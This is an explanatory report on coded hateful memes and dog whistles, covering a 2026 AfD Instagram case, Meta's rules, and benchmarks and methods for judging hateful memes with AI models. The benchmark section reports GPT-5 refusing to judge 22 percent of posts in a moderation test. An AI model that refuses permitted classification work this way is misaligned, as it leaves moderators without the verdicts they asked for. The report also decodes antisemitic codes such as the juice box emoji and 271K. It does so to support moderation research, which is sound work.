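# Coded Hateful Memes and the Innocent Explanations Offered for Them

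## Hateful memes, the rules against them and the two kinds of moderation error

A meme is an image, usually with text, that people copy, alter and share from a common template. Most memes are jokes, but some attack people for their religion, race or a similar trait. Some of these hateful memes are coded, so their hateful meaning depends on a reference that outsiders are unlikely to recognise. Social media companies use software and human reviewers to find and remove hateful memes. Coded memes are especially hard to moderate because the person who posted one can offer an innocent gloss, a harmless reading of the same picture and words.

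### A video about an Austrian painter

In February 2026 a local politician for the AfD, a German far-right party, shared a video on Instagram. Its caption referred to elites who drink children's blood and included a question about whether "an Austrian painter" had been right about them, according to *Hate in Small Portions* (2026), an article on antisemitism on TikTok from VOX-Pol, a research network that studies online extremism. A juice-box emoji accompanied the word "elite". After a national outcry, the politician said that she had recognised none of the references and had not known that Hitler painted or what the emoji stood for.

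People online sometimes call Adolf Hitler the "Austrian painter" because he wanted to be an artist as a young man and failed to get into the academy in Vienna. *Coded language and memes*, an investigation by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, lists the phrase among the nicknames used to refer to him without naming him. It is also common on Instagram. *The Painter Was Right*, a monitoring report from Germany by democ, describes a comment imagining a world in which the painter had won, and classes it as a coded endorsement of Hitler. It was the top-ranked comment under a video with 14.1 million views.

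The juice box emoji is a pun, since "juice" sounds much like "Jews" in English, and VOX-Pol treats it as an established code for Jews. The blood of children refers to the ritual murder myth, the medieval accusation that Jews killed Christian children for their blood. QAnon, a conspiracy movement that began in the United States, has revived the story with a secret "elite" as the culprits. With all three references decoded, the video's question was whether Hitler was right that Jews drink the blood of children.

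Without the coded references, the sentence is bizarre but attacks no people or religion. It is only about whether an unnamed painter was right about an unnamed elite. The antisemitism depends on the references, so somebody who truly missed them would have shared something strange without seeing that it was hateful. Maldita.es notes that people do pass on coded material unwittingly, with the same potential for harm. In this case, it is harder to believe that someone missed the reference to Hitler than that they missed the meaning of the emoji, because Hitler's failed career as a painter is common knowledge in Germany, whereas the emoji is a pun in a foreign language.

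The post alone can't show whether she understood the codes, because the video is the same either way. People who know the codes are presumably more likely to share such a video, so sharing it is some evidence against her, but it falls far short of showing what she knew that day in February. Better evidence would have to come from outside the post, such as what she had shared before or how she answered people who commented on it. VOX-Pol calls the result a deadlock, in which the meaning is plain to those who know the references and deniable to everyone else.

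Accounts of the defence also differ. According to Particle.news' *Brandenburg Antisemitism Chief Files Complaint Over AfD Politician's Hitler-Defending Instagram Repost*, an aggregator's summary of what is evidently the same case, the politician told the broadcaster rbb that she had shared the video in the heat of the moment without watching all of it. That is a different excuse from having seen the references and not understood them, though they could both be true. She deleted the post and apologised, and Brandenburg's state antisemitism commissioner filed a criminal complaint for suspected incitement to hatred. On 12 March 2026 the German daily taz reported that prosecutors in Cottbus were investigating a Brandenburg AfD politician over an antisemitic post, very probably this one.

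German law punishes incitement to hatred only when it is intentional, so a prosecutor has to consider what the person who posted the meme knew. Instagram doesn't have to prove criminal intent to moderate a post.

### What counts as a meme and what counts as hate

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in 1976 for ideas that spread from mind to mind, by analogy with genes. Its everyday meaning is now much narrower. *'Toxic' memes* (Martinez Pandiani, Tjong Kim Sang and Ceolin, 2025), a survey of 158 studies on the automatic analysis of harmful memes, lists the features that researchers ascribe to internet memes. A meme combines picture and words, packs a complicated message into very little space and changes as people alter it. It often combines things that do not belong together. It also refers to popular culture or current events and relies on knowledge that the viewer already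 has.

That reliance matters here, because it means that obscurity is normal in memes and is no sign of hate. Most people have stared at one that made no sense to them because they had not seen the film it came from. A coded meme works in the same way, except that the missing knowledge is what makes it hateful. (The Brandenburg post was a video rather than a still image, but the difficulty it raises is the same.)

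The template also doesn't show whether a meme is hateful. Pepe the Frog began as a comic-strip character and became a harmless meme. According to Maldita.es, the singer Katy Perry used it in 2014 to joke about jet lag. Around 2015, people began to circulate versions of the frog in an SS uniform, with antisemitic slogans. A platform that removed every Pepe would delete harmless jokes along with the hateful versions, so someone has to judge each copy.

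Moderators judge a meme against the platform's rules. Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, sets out its rules in its Hateful Conduct policy, which it renamed and loosened in January 2025. Meta defines hateful conduct as a direct attack on people because of a protected characteristic. The protected characteristics are race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religious affiliation, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity and serious disease. Slurs and dehumanising comparisons are typical attacks. The definition leaves out attacks on concepts and institutions, so a user may mock a religion's doctrine but not call its followers vermin.

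Under this definition, the case against the Brandenburg video depends almost entirely on whether the juice box and the blood refer to Jews, who are a protected group, or only to "elites", who are not. (Praise of Hitler comes under a separate Meta policy, on dangerous organisations and individuals.) What the poster knew is irrelevant to the definition. Meta can therefore accept the politician's entire defence and still remove the video if anyone who understands the imagery would see it as an attack on Jews.

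The poster's intention does matter in two exceptions to Meta's rules. Meta allows people to repeat hateful speech to condemn it or report on it if their intention is clear; where it is unclear, Meta may remove the post. It also allows some satire that would otherwise break the rules, but only if the poster is satirising the offending elements or attributing them to somebody else to mock or criticise that person. Richard Kuchta, an analyst at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism, made a similar distinction when he told Maldita.es that humor that spreads an ideology and humor that ridicules it are "two completely different things."

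The politician's defence fits neither exception. She claimed ignorance, which Meta's policy does not excuse, rather than saying she was mocking or exposing the blood myth. A poster who says "I was making fun of Nazis" has a much stronger defence, because that claim, if true, changes whether the post breaks the rules. So even if a moderator believes an innocent explanation, it may not excuse the post.

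Maldita.es found that platforms' community guidelines generally do not expressly forbid coded or ambiguous material, though they do forbid hate speech and the glorification of Nazism, while allowing historical and educational posts about Hitler. TikTok explicitly prohibits "coded messages used by hate groups to communicate without appearing hateful". Even with such a rule, moderators still have to decide whether a particular image, such as a juice box, is a code.

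### From upload to appeal

Large platforms tend to put questionable posts through the same stages, though the details differ. The first is a classifier, a program trained on thousands of labelled examples to score how likely a post is to break a given rule. The platform then sets thresholds for acting on the score. To use illustrative figures, it might delete anything above 0.95, ignore anything below 0.5 and send the rest for a closer look. Users can also report posts. Maldita.es cites a study of online extremist language which found that automatic detection was not effective enough to stop hateful content before it spread, so platforms still depend on these reports. Coded memes are harder to catch this way because many of the people who understand them enjoy them, while many who would object miss the meaning.

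A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, may review the post next. Unlike a classifier, which returns a number, it can take the written policy as input along with the post and give a verdict with written reasons. A vision-language model takes images as well as text, so it is the natural choice for memes. Meta announced in January 2025 that it had begun to use language models for a second opinion on some content before enforcing its rules.

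Human reviewers take many of the cases that remain. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues report that crowdworkers in the Global South, especially in the Philippines, India and Kenya, do much of this work, and that prolonged exposure to the material puts their mental health at risk. Kye Allen, a researcher at Oxford, told Maldita.es that moderators may not know some very specific historical references, such as posts honouring the Blue Division, the Spaniards who fought alongside Hitler in the Second World War. Allen added that platforms do not apply the same processes consistently across languages.

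The last stage is the appeal. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, users can contest a removal, and qualified staff must supervise the decision, which cannot be left to software alone. A few disputes over posts on Meta's platforms go on to the Oversight Board, an outside body whose rulings on individual posts Meta has agreed to follow. Unless the poster put an explanation in the caption, an appeal is usually the first chance to offer one, after a moderator or software has already judged the meme without it.

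### Judging a stranger's post and answering a user

So far the model has been judging posts by people it does not interact with, who may never learn that a model was involved. Based on the model's verdict, the platform leaves the post up, deletes it or escalates it for review. If the model is wrong, a reviewer can overrule it, or a user can report a post it let through.

Vision-language models also process memes when they are used as assistants, such as ChatGPT. In this setting, the user uploads the picture and explains it. Somebody might send a still from the Brandenburg video, describe it as a silly joke about a painter and a fruit drink, and ask for a translation or for five more memes like it. The assistant receives the innocent explanation along with the image, before making any judgement, and from the person it is there to help. It usually has no record of what the user has posted elsewhere,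 and no second reviewer reads its answer before the user does.

An assistant also has different choices from a moderator. A moderator mainly decides whether the post stays up, but an assistant can explain that the picture has a known antisemitic meaning, translate the text with a note, ask what the user wants it for, or decline to make new versions. The person asking also may not have made the meme. A mother who has found the picture on her son's phone might sincerely give the same puzzled description when she uploads it. The assistant would fail her if it refused to discuss the picture or assured her that it is about fruit juice.

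A model might recognise the code every time a platform asks whether a meme is hateful, yet still accept a user's claim that the picture is harmless. A test result from one setting therefore may not hold in the other.

### Missed hate and over-flagging

Judgments about whether a meme is hateful can go wrong in two ways. Missed hate, or a false negative, is hateful content judged harmless. Over-flagging, or a false positive, is harmless content, including real humor, judged hateful. In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 memes are hateful. A judge who catches 180 of them has a recall (the share of hateful items caught) of 90 percent and misses 20. If the same judge also flags 5 percent of the 9,800 harmless memes, that makes 490 cases of over-flagging, so nearly three in four of the 670 flagged memes are harmless. In general, when hate is rare, even a small error rate on harmless posts produces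 many wrong removals.

Missed hate mostly harms the people a meme attacks. DW's *Instagram accounts glorify Nazi Germany, distort Holocaust* (2026) describes numerous accounts that post admiring portraits of Wehrmacht and SS officers and leave out their crimes. Victims' organisations call this an attack on the dignity of the survivors. The harm grows with the audience, which platforms can themselves enlarge. For example, democ found that Instagram's ranking consistently put antisemitic comments in the most prominent positions. Missed hate also harms bystanders. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues list desensitisation and the normalisation of extremist behavior among the risks researchers associate with harmful memes. Such gradual effects are hard to measure and even harder to trace to a single image.

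Over-flagging penalizes people who did nothing wrong. They lose a post and sometimes an account, and the penalty implies that they are bigots. People who mock or document extremism are especially at risk because they have to show what they oppose. The Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, the city's parliament, has published an official answer about one such case, which arose under criminal law rather than platform rules. Somebody had posted a montage in which Hitler asks for Czechoslovakia and promises to attack nobody else, while Vladimir Putin asks for Ukraine and promises the same. A member of the public filed a criminal complaint because the montage showed a swastika, and German law restricts the display of Nazi symbols. The montage plainly compares Putin to Hitler to condemn him, but anyone who looks only for the symbol will flag it.

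A platform can always reduce one error by accepting more of the other. If it lowers the score at which it deletes posts, for example, it misses less hate but removes more jokes. Reducing both errors at once takes better judgement, which for a coded meme means knowing the reference and understanding how the poster has used it.

Wrongful removals are also easier to notice than missed hate. When a platform removes a harmless joke, the person who posted it knows and can appeal. When a coded hateful meme stays up, often nobody complains, because the viewers who would be offended did not recognise it. A platform that counts successful appeals therefore learns something about its over-flagging but very little about the hate it missed.

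## Hate that appears only when image and text are read together

To understand a coded meme, the viewer has to know the code and also read the picture and the words together. A picture and a sentence that are each harmless alone can make a hateful meme when combined. Researchers call this multimodal hate, from "modality", their word for a channel such as image or text.

Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, illustrated the idea with an example that is mean rather than hateful. The sentence "love the way you smell today" is a compliment, and a photograph of a skunk is harmless. Printed over the photograph, the sentence implies that somebody stinks. The insult disappears if the picture is changed to roses or the words are changed to "skunks have a very particular smell". A meme that works this way is hateful if the combination insults a protected group.

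In many hateful memes, the text or the image is hateful on its own, which researchers call unimodal hate. For example, a racial slur used as an insult is hateful over almost any picture, and a drawing of an ethnic group as vermin is hateful without a caption.

Implicit hate is hate expressed indirectly, through metaphor, irony or a stereotype, without a slur or a threat. It can be entirely in the text, as in a sentence that compares immigrants to weeds, whereas multimodal hate appears only when image and text are read together. Coded memes also require knowledge that outsiders lack. The skunk meme is multimodal but not coded, because everyone knows that skunks smell. The phrase "Austrian painter" is a code that works without a picture.

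### How the Hateful Memes Challenge was built

Kiela and colleagues, who worked at Facebook (now Meta), wanted a test that a model could pass only by combining image and text. They started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States. After they removed duplicates and images that were not memes, 162,000 remained. Trained annotators then discarded memes that were not in English or that contained nudity, calls to violence or some other prohibited material. They also discarded memes with slurs, because a model could recognize those as hateful from the text alone. This left about 46,000 candidates.

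The researchers could not republish strangers' pictures without a licence, so they rebuilt the memes. Annotators searched Getty Images for a stock photograph that preserved each meme's meaning, then placed the original words over it. If they found no such photograph, they dropped the meme.

Other annotators, trained for four hours on a definition of hate close to Facebook's, rated each rebuilt meme as hateful, not hateful or unsure. Experts settled serious disagreements, and the team dropped memes on which the experts disagreed. The annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.68 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Kiela and colleagues called this moderate and took it as a sign that the judgement is difficult.

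The annotators then looked for benign confounders for each hateful meme. A benign confounder is a near-copy with the image or the text replaced so that the meme is no longer hateful. In the skunk example, the picture of roses makes an image confounder and the sentence about skunks' particular smell makes a text confounder. If no new text could make a meme harmless, the image was hateful by itself, and if no new image could, the hate was probably in the text, though the annotators might have failed to find a suitable photograph. Almost all the unimodal hate, meaning hate carried by the image or the text alone, was in the text.

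The finished dataset has 10,000 memes, each of which took an average of 27 minutes of annotators' time. Half of the memes in the test portion are hateful (40 percent multimodal hate and 10 percent unimodal hate). The other half consists of image confounders (20 percent), text confounders (20 percent), and ordinary harmless memes (10 percent).

Confounders make a text-only program fail because it receives the same input for the skunk and the roses. It must classify both memes the same way, so it gets one wrong. An image-only program has the same problem with the two skunk memes. Without confounders, such a program could do well by learning shortcuts. If the words "black" and "white" appeared mostly in hateful memes, for example, it could flag every meme that contained them. The confounders put the same words into harmless memes too, which makes the shortcut much less useful.

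### Results in 2020 and the objection from real memes

Random guessing would score 50 percent on this test. The image-only programs that Kiela and colleagues tried in 2020 scored about 53 percent, and a text-only program scored 63 percent. The best model that combined image and text, a version of Visual BERT, scored 69.5 percent. A separate group of trained, non-expert annotators scored 84.7 percent. The text-only program probably beat guessing partly because the test includes unimodal hate, almost all of which is in the text.

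The 15-point gap between people and models no longer exists. In 2026 a model trained for the task scored 83.5 percent, as described below. But a model that matches people on this test may still do much worse on the memes people actually post.

Half of the memes in the test are hateful, while hate is far rarer on most platforms, and many of the harmless ones are near-copies that annotators designed to mislead software. Accuracy on the test is therefore a poor measure of how many posts a platform would wrongly remove. Kiela and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was not necessarily representative. They also argued that rebuilding the memes helped by preventing models from picking up on traces of the tools people had used to make the originals.

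Rebuilding memes with stock photographs has a serious drawback for coded memes, however. Some depend on one particular image, such as Pepe the Frog in an SS uniform. No stock photograph preserves that meaning, so the annotators would have had to drop such memes. The dataset is therefore a good test of whether a model can combine a picture with a sentence, but a weaker test of whether it recognises the symbols extremists use. Researchers still rely on it heavily, and some have since relabelled its memes by tone and content.

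### Toxic parts that combine into something harmless

Combining image and text can also remove hate. The montage of Hitler and Putin described earlier contains a swastika, but its overall message is against aggression. Someone may also share a hateful meme with a comment criticizing it. A model that judges a post by adding up its toxic parts will flag both.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, built a benchmark called H-VLI (Hate via Vision-Language Interplay) that separates these cases. It contains 5,569 posts, each with an image and a text, and labels the text alone, the image alone and the combination. AI models labeled the text and image separately, and three graduate students in psychology or sociology judged each combination.

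The researchers used the labels to sort the posts by difficulty. In the "Easy" posts (62.5 percent), the combination is hateful if either part is, and otherwise harmless. In the "Normal" posts (23.6 percent), one part is toxic but the other neutralises it, as when someone posts a meme that threatens transgender women and calls it violence and hate speech in a comment. In most of the "Hard" posts (13.8 percent), two harmless parts combine into hate, like the skunk and the compliment. These make up 9.2 percent of the benchmark. In the other 4.7 percent, both parts look toxic alone but the combination is harmless.

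Sun and colleagues took many of the posts from an older Twitter collection, which had been gathered by searching for hateful keywords and so contained few posts with innocent-looking text. To add more of these, they had AI models write captions for real images, though they acknowledge that these captions may lack the messiness of real posts. They also discarded 2,593 posts on which the annotators did not agree well enough, and another 276 on which the annotators' verdict differed from the intended one. This filtering raised agreement from 0.59 to 0.94. It makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes many of the posts that people would argue about, which matter most when a poster offers an innocent explanation.

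A program that flags a post whenever its image or its text is toxic on its own would, by definition, get every Easy post right and every Normal and Hard post wrong. It would be right on about 61 percent of the test posts without any ability to combine image and text. A high score on the Easy posts is therefore weak evidence that a program understands image and text together.

The table gives the percentage of posts that three models judged correctly when asked only whether a post was hateful. The last column gives recall. In the rows marked "debate", the model decided after reading an argument between two other AI agents.

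| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 39 | 62 | 94 |
| GPT-4o, debate | 90 | 77 | 79 | 86 |
| GPT-5 | 94 | 51 | 25 | 68 |
| GPT-5, debate | 93 | 87 | 69 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 | 61 | 78 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 87 | 74 | 79 | 86 |

All the Normal posts are harmless, so every mistake on them is over-flagging. Without the debate, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 61 percent of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro 39 percent. The Hard scores are more difficult to interpret because they mix missed hate with over-flagging. About 60 percent of the Hard test posts are hateful, so a model that flagged everything would score about 60 percent, close to GPT-4o's 62 percent.

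GPT-5's scores leave out the 22 percent of posts that it refused to judge. In a version of the test that also asked for the type of hate, it refused about two thirds of the posts whose two parts are toxic separately but harmless together. A platform can't skip the posts a model refuses, so it would have to send them to another model or a person. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

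The debate method, which Sun and colleagues call ARCADE, imitates a trial. One AI agent, the prosecutor, looks for hateful readings of the post, while another, the defender, looks for harmless ones, such as satire or condemnation. The model under test then acts as judge. If the prosecutor finds an obvious slur or symbol, the two agents exchange arguments only once; otherwise they can argue for several rounds.

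With the debate, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 23 percent of Normal posts, down from 61 percent, but the share of hateful posts it missed rose from 6 to 14 percent. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro were similar. GPT-5 improved on both measures, though the comparison is not exact because it also refused far fewer posts in the debate. A debate also can't supply missing knowledge. In one failure, the prosecutor did not recognize a slang term that likens women to a kitchen appliance. It found nothing to accuse, so the method classified the meme as harmless before the defender had argued.

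### Models that explain a meme before judging it

A moderator who receives only the label "hateful" has to work out the reason. An explanation that names the target and the type of attack is more useful, and it gives a reviewer something specific to check if the poster appeals. For several years, however, models that explained a meme before judging it did worse than models that gave only a verdict, even though working out the meaning first would seem to help.

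Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO-HM*, identified two reasons for this. The explanations often failed to name the group under attack or the rule the meme broke, and telling the model only whether it was right or wrong during training taught it little about how to reason. They compared this with training human moderators, who study a detailed policy rather than just looking at thousands of memes with yes-or-no labels.

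Their method therefore starts with a policy manual. The model, a seven-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open model Qwen, first learns to name the target and the type of attack. It then practises writing explanations and receives rewards for correct answers. This practice covers only these detailed questions at first, and later adds whether the meme is hateful.

The model also receives a reward that depends on how certain it is after writing its explanation. If *p* is the probability it then gives to the verdict "hateful", its uncertainty is the entropy

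H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At p = 0.5, the explanation leaves the model undecided and H is 1. At p = 0.99, H is only 0.08. The model gets the full extra reward if its verdict is correct and H is at most 0.1, which means it is about 99 percent sure. A wrong verdict at that confidence reduces the reward, and a less confident one reduces it by less, so the model learns to be confident only when its explanation leads to the right answer.

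Mei and colleagues measured the results with F1, a score that combines recall with precision (the share of flagged memes that are hateful). On the Hateful Memes data, ordinary training gave an F1 of 75.0 without explanations and 74.5 with them. ExPO-HM reached 81.1, slightly above the 80.2 of the best earlier model that gave verdicts directly. Human raters found that ExPO-HM's explanations always supported its verdicts, but rated the explanations only 2.2 out of 4 for helpfulness.

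In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argued that learning to explain and learning to judge interfere with each other, so a model should learn them separately. In their method, ProKDA, AI agents search Wikipedia for the background to each training meme, then write down what the text means, what the image shows and what the two mean together. The model trains on this material before it learns to give a yes-or-no verdict. Finally, it trains further on the memes it is least sure about.

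With the same Qwen model, ProKDA reached 83.5 percent accuracy on the Hateful Memes data. The untrained model scored 63.4 percent, hardly better than the text-only program of 2020. Training on verdicts alone raised this to 75.6 percent, and training it on background knowledge first raised it to 81.9 percent. Practice on difficult memes added the remaining 1.6 points. Background knowledge evidently matters a great deal, even on this dataset, which lost many coded images when it was rebuilt.

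Despite its purpose, ProKDA gives its verdict without first writing an explanation, and explains the meme only in response to a separate question. Human raters scored these explanations at about 4 out of 5 for informativeness and persuasiveness, compared with about 2.4 for the untrained model. Because ProKDA explains the meme separately from its verdict, a good explanation shows that the model can describe the meme, but not necessarily why the model flagged it.

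### What these models still miss

One meme appears in both research teams' published examples of their remaining errors. It shows a person with the words "potato is my favorite color of the alphabet". The annotators labelled it hateful because it uses the nonsense to mock people with intellectual disabilities. ExPO-HM classified it as harmless and explained it as a joke about liking the letter P, an innocent explanation that no poster had supplied.

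The other published errors are similar. ExPO-HM missed a meme that used the 11 September 2001 attacks against immigrants, and another that called the people in a picture trash. ProKDA missed a meme about "vegetable soup" that mocked people with disabilities. None of these memes names the group it attacks. The viewer has to identify the group from the picture or the implication and then recognise that the policy protects it, which the models failed to do. Xu and colleagues note that people may also misjudge such memes. These examples are all missed hate, so they don't show what kinds of harmless memes the two models wrongly flag.

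An accuracy score can also count a verdict as a success when the model has misunderstood the meme. Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, read the justifications that four small or older models gave for their verdicts on 500 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset. GPT-4o mini correctly flagged a racist meme about Black children, but its justification cited a harmless phrase from the meme's template and left out the words that made it racist. LLaVA-7B, a small open model, correctly flagged a misogynistic meme but cited a phrase that did not appear in it.

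ExPO-HM has the same weakness. For a picture of dogs captioned "a group of men", its verdict of "hateful" matched the dataset's label, but part of its explanation was that the meme showed prejudice against animals. If a moderator relied on that explanation in an appeal, the poster could easily refute it.

Chowdhury and colleagues also found that all four models classified a meme mocking a child with cancer as harmless. The models' outputs identified the joke but not whom it ridiculed. LLaVA-7B's classification of a Holocaust joke changed when the researchers added three example memes to its instructions. These are selected cases, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

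### Other languages and cultures

The Hateful Memes dataset is in English and comes from American groups. To see how models perform elsewhere, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, tested seven general vision-language models on existing datasets in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish. They gave the instructions either in English or in the language of the meme, and in some tests they added one labelled example of each kind of meme, chosen by native speakers. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on average, but with English instructions its F1 ranged from 61 in Bengali to 76 in Arabic.

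Platforms sometimes translate foreign posts into English before checking them. Wang and colleagues tested this by translating the captions with Google Translate, and found that the models generally did worse. For example, in one Arabic meme, somebody complains during a lovers' quarrel in words that translate literally as "You made me hate girls." Arabic speakers understand this as a harmless exaggeration, but in English it looks like a statement of hatred towards women. Translation can also hide hate by turning a regional political reference into a neutral phrase.

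The damage may be smaller than measured in this test, however. The researchers translated the caption but left any words inside the image in the original language, so the model received a mix of languages. A platform that translated both might lose less.

Wang and colleagues recommend giving instructions in the meme's language, but their results only partly support this. Without examples, such instructions lowered the average F1 of five of the seven models. With examples, they raised it for four models and lowered it for three, one of them only very slightly.

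These averages obscure how the errors changed. When the instructions were in Arabic instead of English, GPT-4o mini missed 7 percent of the hateful Arabic memes, down from 14 percent, but wrongly flagged 57 percent of the harmless ones, up from 22 percent. About 13 percent of the memes in the Arabic dataset are hateful, so in 1,000 such memes the Arabic instructions would catch about 9 more hateful memes and wrongly flag about 300 more harmless ones. When the researchers added the labelled examples to the Arabic instructions, the model wrongly flagged only 10 percent of the harmless memes but missed 36 percent of the hateful ones.

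Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o mini's safety training was mostly in English, so it reacted to sensitive Arabic words without understanding the context. This explanation would fit the pattern, but they did not examine the training.

Differences between the languages may be partly cultural, but they also reflect how each dataset defines hate and selects memes. The Arabic dataset focuses on political propaganda, while the Spanish one comes from Mexico and has a separate label for inappropriate content. The German results are especially weak evidence. The main models' error rates appear to rest on only 19 memes, so a single meme can change a rate by 9 percentage points or more. The German memes also come from a collection that Wang and colleagues describe as translated English memes.

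The researchers also tested two older kinds of specialised model, which they trained on one language at a time. These did well in their training language and sometimes in a related one, such as Italian after training on Spanish. In more distant languages, their scores fell sharply and the general models outperformed them.

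## Dog whistles and how well language models recognise them

A model that combines a picture and its caption perfectly will still misjudge a coded meme if it cannot recognise the code. Many of these codes are dog whistles, which are expressions or images that have an ordinary meaning for most people and a second meaning for a chosen audience. The name comes from whistles pitched so high that dogs can hear them but people cannot. The ordinary meaning gives the speaker deniability, because they can disown the second meaning even though the chosen audience has understood it.

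A dog whistle's second meaning doesn't have to be hateful. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) cites "wonder-working power", a phrase that signals to evangelical Christians that a politician is one of them but sounds like ordinary rhetoric to everyone else. The paper also notes that people use coded language to get around authoritarian censors, and that members of minorities may use it for their own safety. A system that detects hidden meanings could expose these people too.

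### Who notices a dog whistle and who intends it

In a 2018 chapter on political manipulation, the philosopher Jennifer Saul classified dog whistles by whether the speaker intends them and whether the target audience notices them.

An overt dog whistle is one that its intended audience consciously recognises and everyone else misses. The evangelical phrase is overt in this sense, and so are most codes in hateful memes, since insiders can't enjoy a reference they don't recognise.

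A covert dog whistle works on people who do not notice it. Saul's best-known example is a 1988 television advertisement supporting George H. W. Bush's presidential campaign. It featured Willie Horton, a Black convicted murderer who had raped a woman while on leave from prison. The advertisement stirred viewers' racial attitudes without mentioning race, so they could believe they were reacting only to crime. Such an appeal tends to fail once somebody points it out, because viewers who reject open racism become wary of it.

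Saul calls a dog whistle unintentional when someone uses the same words or images without meaning to send the hidden message, but with the same effect. Television journalists did this when they replayed the Horton advertisement as news. By pleading ignorance, the Brandenburg politician in effect claimed that her dog whistle was unintentional. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, note that Saul counts such cases as dog whistles, whereas the legal scholar Ian Haney-López treats intent as essential.

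### How listeners arrive at the second meaning

The linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready explain a dog whistle's second meaning through the speaker's persona, the kind of person the speaker appears to be. Mendelsohn and colleagues illustrate this account with a 2019 speech in which the US senator Josh Hawley attacked a "cosmopolitan elite". Many listeners would have heard a complaint about worldly, well-travelled people. Others associated the phrase with an antisemitic persona and so took "cosmopolitan" to mean "Jewish". Hawley rejected that interpretation.

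Some dog whistles reveal only the speaker's persona. Evangelicals who hear "wonder-working power" recognise the persona, but the meaning of the sentence stays the same. With "cosmopolitan", recognising the persona also changes whom listeners take the sentence to be about.

Henderson and McCready treat this as a matter of probability. Listeners start with some idea of who is speaking and revise it when they hear the words:

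odds after = odds before × (how often antisemites use the phrase ÷ how often other people use it)

Suppose antisemites use a phrase 20 times as often as other people. If 1 in 100 speakers in some setting is an antisemite, hearing the phrase raises the odds that the speaker is one from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17 percent. On a forum where half the members are antisemites, the odds become 20:1, or about 95 percent. Because the setting matters this much, a moderator who sees only the post lacks much of the information an insider uses.

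### Slurs, euphemisms and other things that are not dog whistles

A slur insults a group openly. Outsiders usually understand it, so the speaker has no innocent meaning to fall back on.

A euphemism replaces a blunt expression with a gentler one, such as "passed away" for "died". Everyone is supposed to understand a euphemism, while a dog whistle depends on some listeners missing its coded meaning.

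A reclaimed term is a slur that members of the targeted group have adopted for themselves. Like a dog whistle, it changes meaning with the speaker, but the speaker is not hiding anything. Hostile outsiders can also take over a group's own words. Mendelsohn and colleagues list "goy", a Yiddish word for someone who is not Jewish, as a dog whistle because antisemites use it to signal to one another. A filter that flags the word will also flag Jews who use it in the ordinary way.

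People also change a word's spelling so that software fails to match it but human readers still recognise it easily. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from giving an existing word or sign a new meaning, which is how most dog whistles work. The juice box emoji, for example, can mislead both software and people who do not know the pun.

Finally, dog whistles differ from extremist groups' jargon. Outsiders who meet an invented word on an extremist forum know that it is unfamiliar, but they think a dog whistle's meaning is clear and have no reason to look it up.

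### A number, an emoji and a gesture

The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that combats antisemitism, includes the number 271K in its guide *Coded Hate*. The number refers to the false claim that only about 271,000 Jews died in the Holocaust, rather than six million. Most people who write 271 are giving a price or a house number, so it fits the definition of a dog whistle. A post that says outright that 271,000 Jews died is no longer coded, and any reader can recognise it as Holocaust denial.

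The juice box emoji is another example. The Algemeiner's *Antisemitism Now Speaks in Code* (2026) points out that the emoji means only a drink in a conversation about food. The words around it in the Brandenburg video make that meaning much less plausible.

The OK sign is a circle made with thumb and forefinger. TheBlaze, a conservative American outlet, reported that the ADL had added it to its database of hate symbols because extremists had adopted it. Divers still use it to signal that they are well. A white supremacist who makes the sign in a photograph reveals a persona but makes no statement about any group. The sign is therefore a dog whistle, but by itself it is hard to call an attack on people under Meta's rules.

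Some coded signs express political support without being hateful, so a moderator who recognises one learns only which party the poster supports. According to Worldcrunch, people have posted blue hearts tens of thousands of times to show support for the AfD, and not all of them know the other far-right signals.

The definition also excludes some of the ADL's examples, such as "Jew daycare", an antisemitic phrase for employers of women. The guide describes it as a dog whistle, but the phrase mentions Jews openly and has no ordinary meaning for most people, so it is closer to jargon.

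### Whether models know what the codes mean

Mendelsohn and colleagues collected 340 English-language dog whistles, mostly American, from academic papers, journalism and online wikis. Their glossary gives each term's hidden meaning, the persona it signals and a real example. They then asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, what the terms meant. They tried 480 variants of the terms in each of 12 versions of the question, and one researcher read all 5,760 answers.

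GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning in only 8.5 percent of its answers when the question neither defined a dog whistle nor hinted at a secret. The figure rose to 54.3 percent when the question included a definition and the word "secretly". GPT-3 evidently knew many of the codes but rarely mentioned them without such hints, which moderators don't get when they review a post. It also did worse on codes from the internet than on those from offline politics (29 percent against 56 percent). The test did not include innocent words, so it didn't measure how often GPT-3 would have invented a secret meaning.

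Newer language models also depend on context to understand coded terms. In *IYKYK* (2025), De Kock, Talat and colleagues studied the vocabulary of two forums: Stormfront, which is white supremacist, and Incels, a misogynist forum whose members call themselves involuntarily celibate. They asked Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to define the groups' terms, and experts graded the definitions. The model defined 44.7 percent of the Incels terms correctly without context and 90.3 percent when it also received ten posts that used the term. It did worse on Stormfront's terms. Incels terms are easier to work out because members build many new words from the same few parts.

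Examples seem to help a model when they show the code in use, but unrelated ones can make its judgements worse. In tests by Chowdhury and colleagues, LLaVA-7B changed its verdict on a Holocaust joke when given examples on other subjects, and it stopped recognising the Nazi soldiers in the picture.

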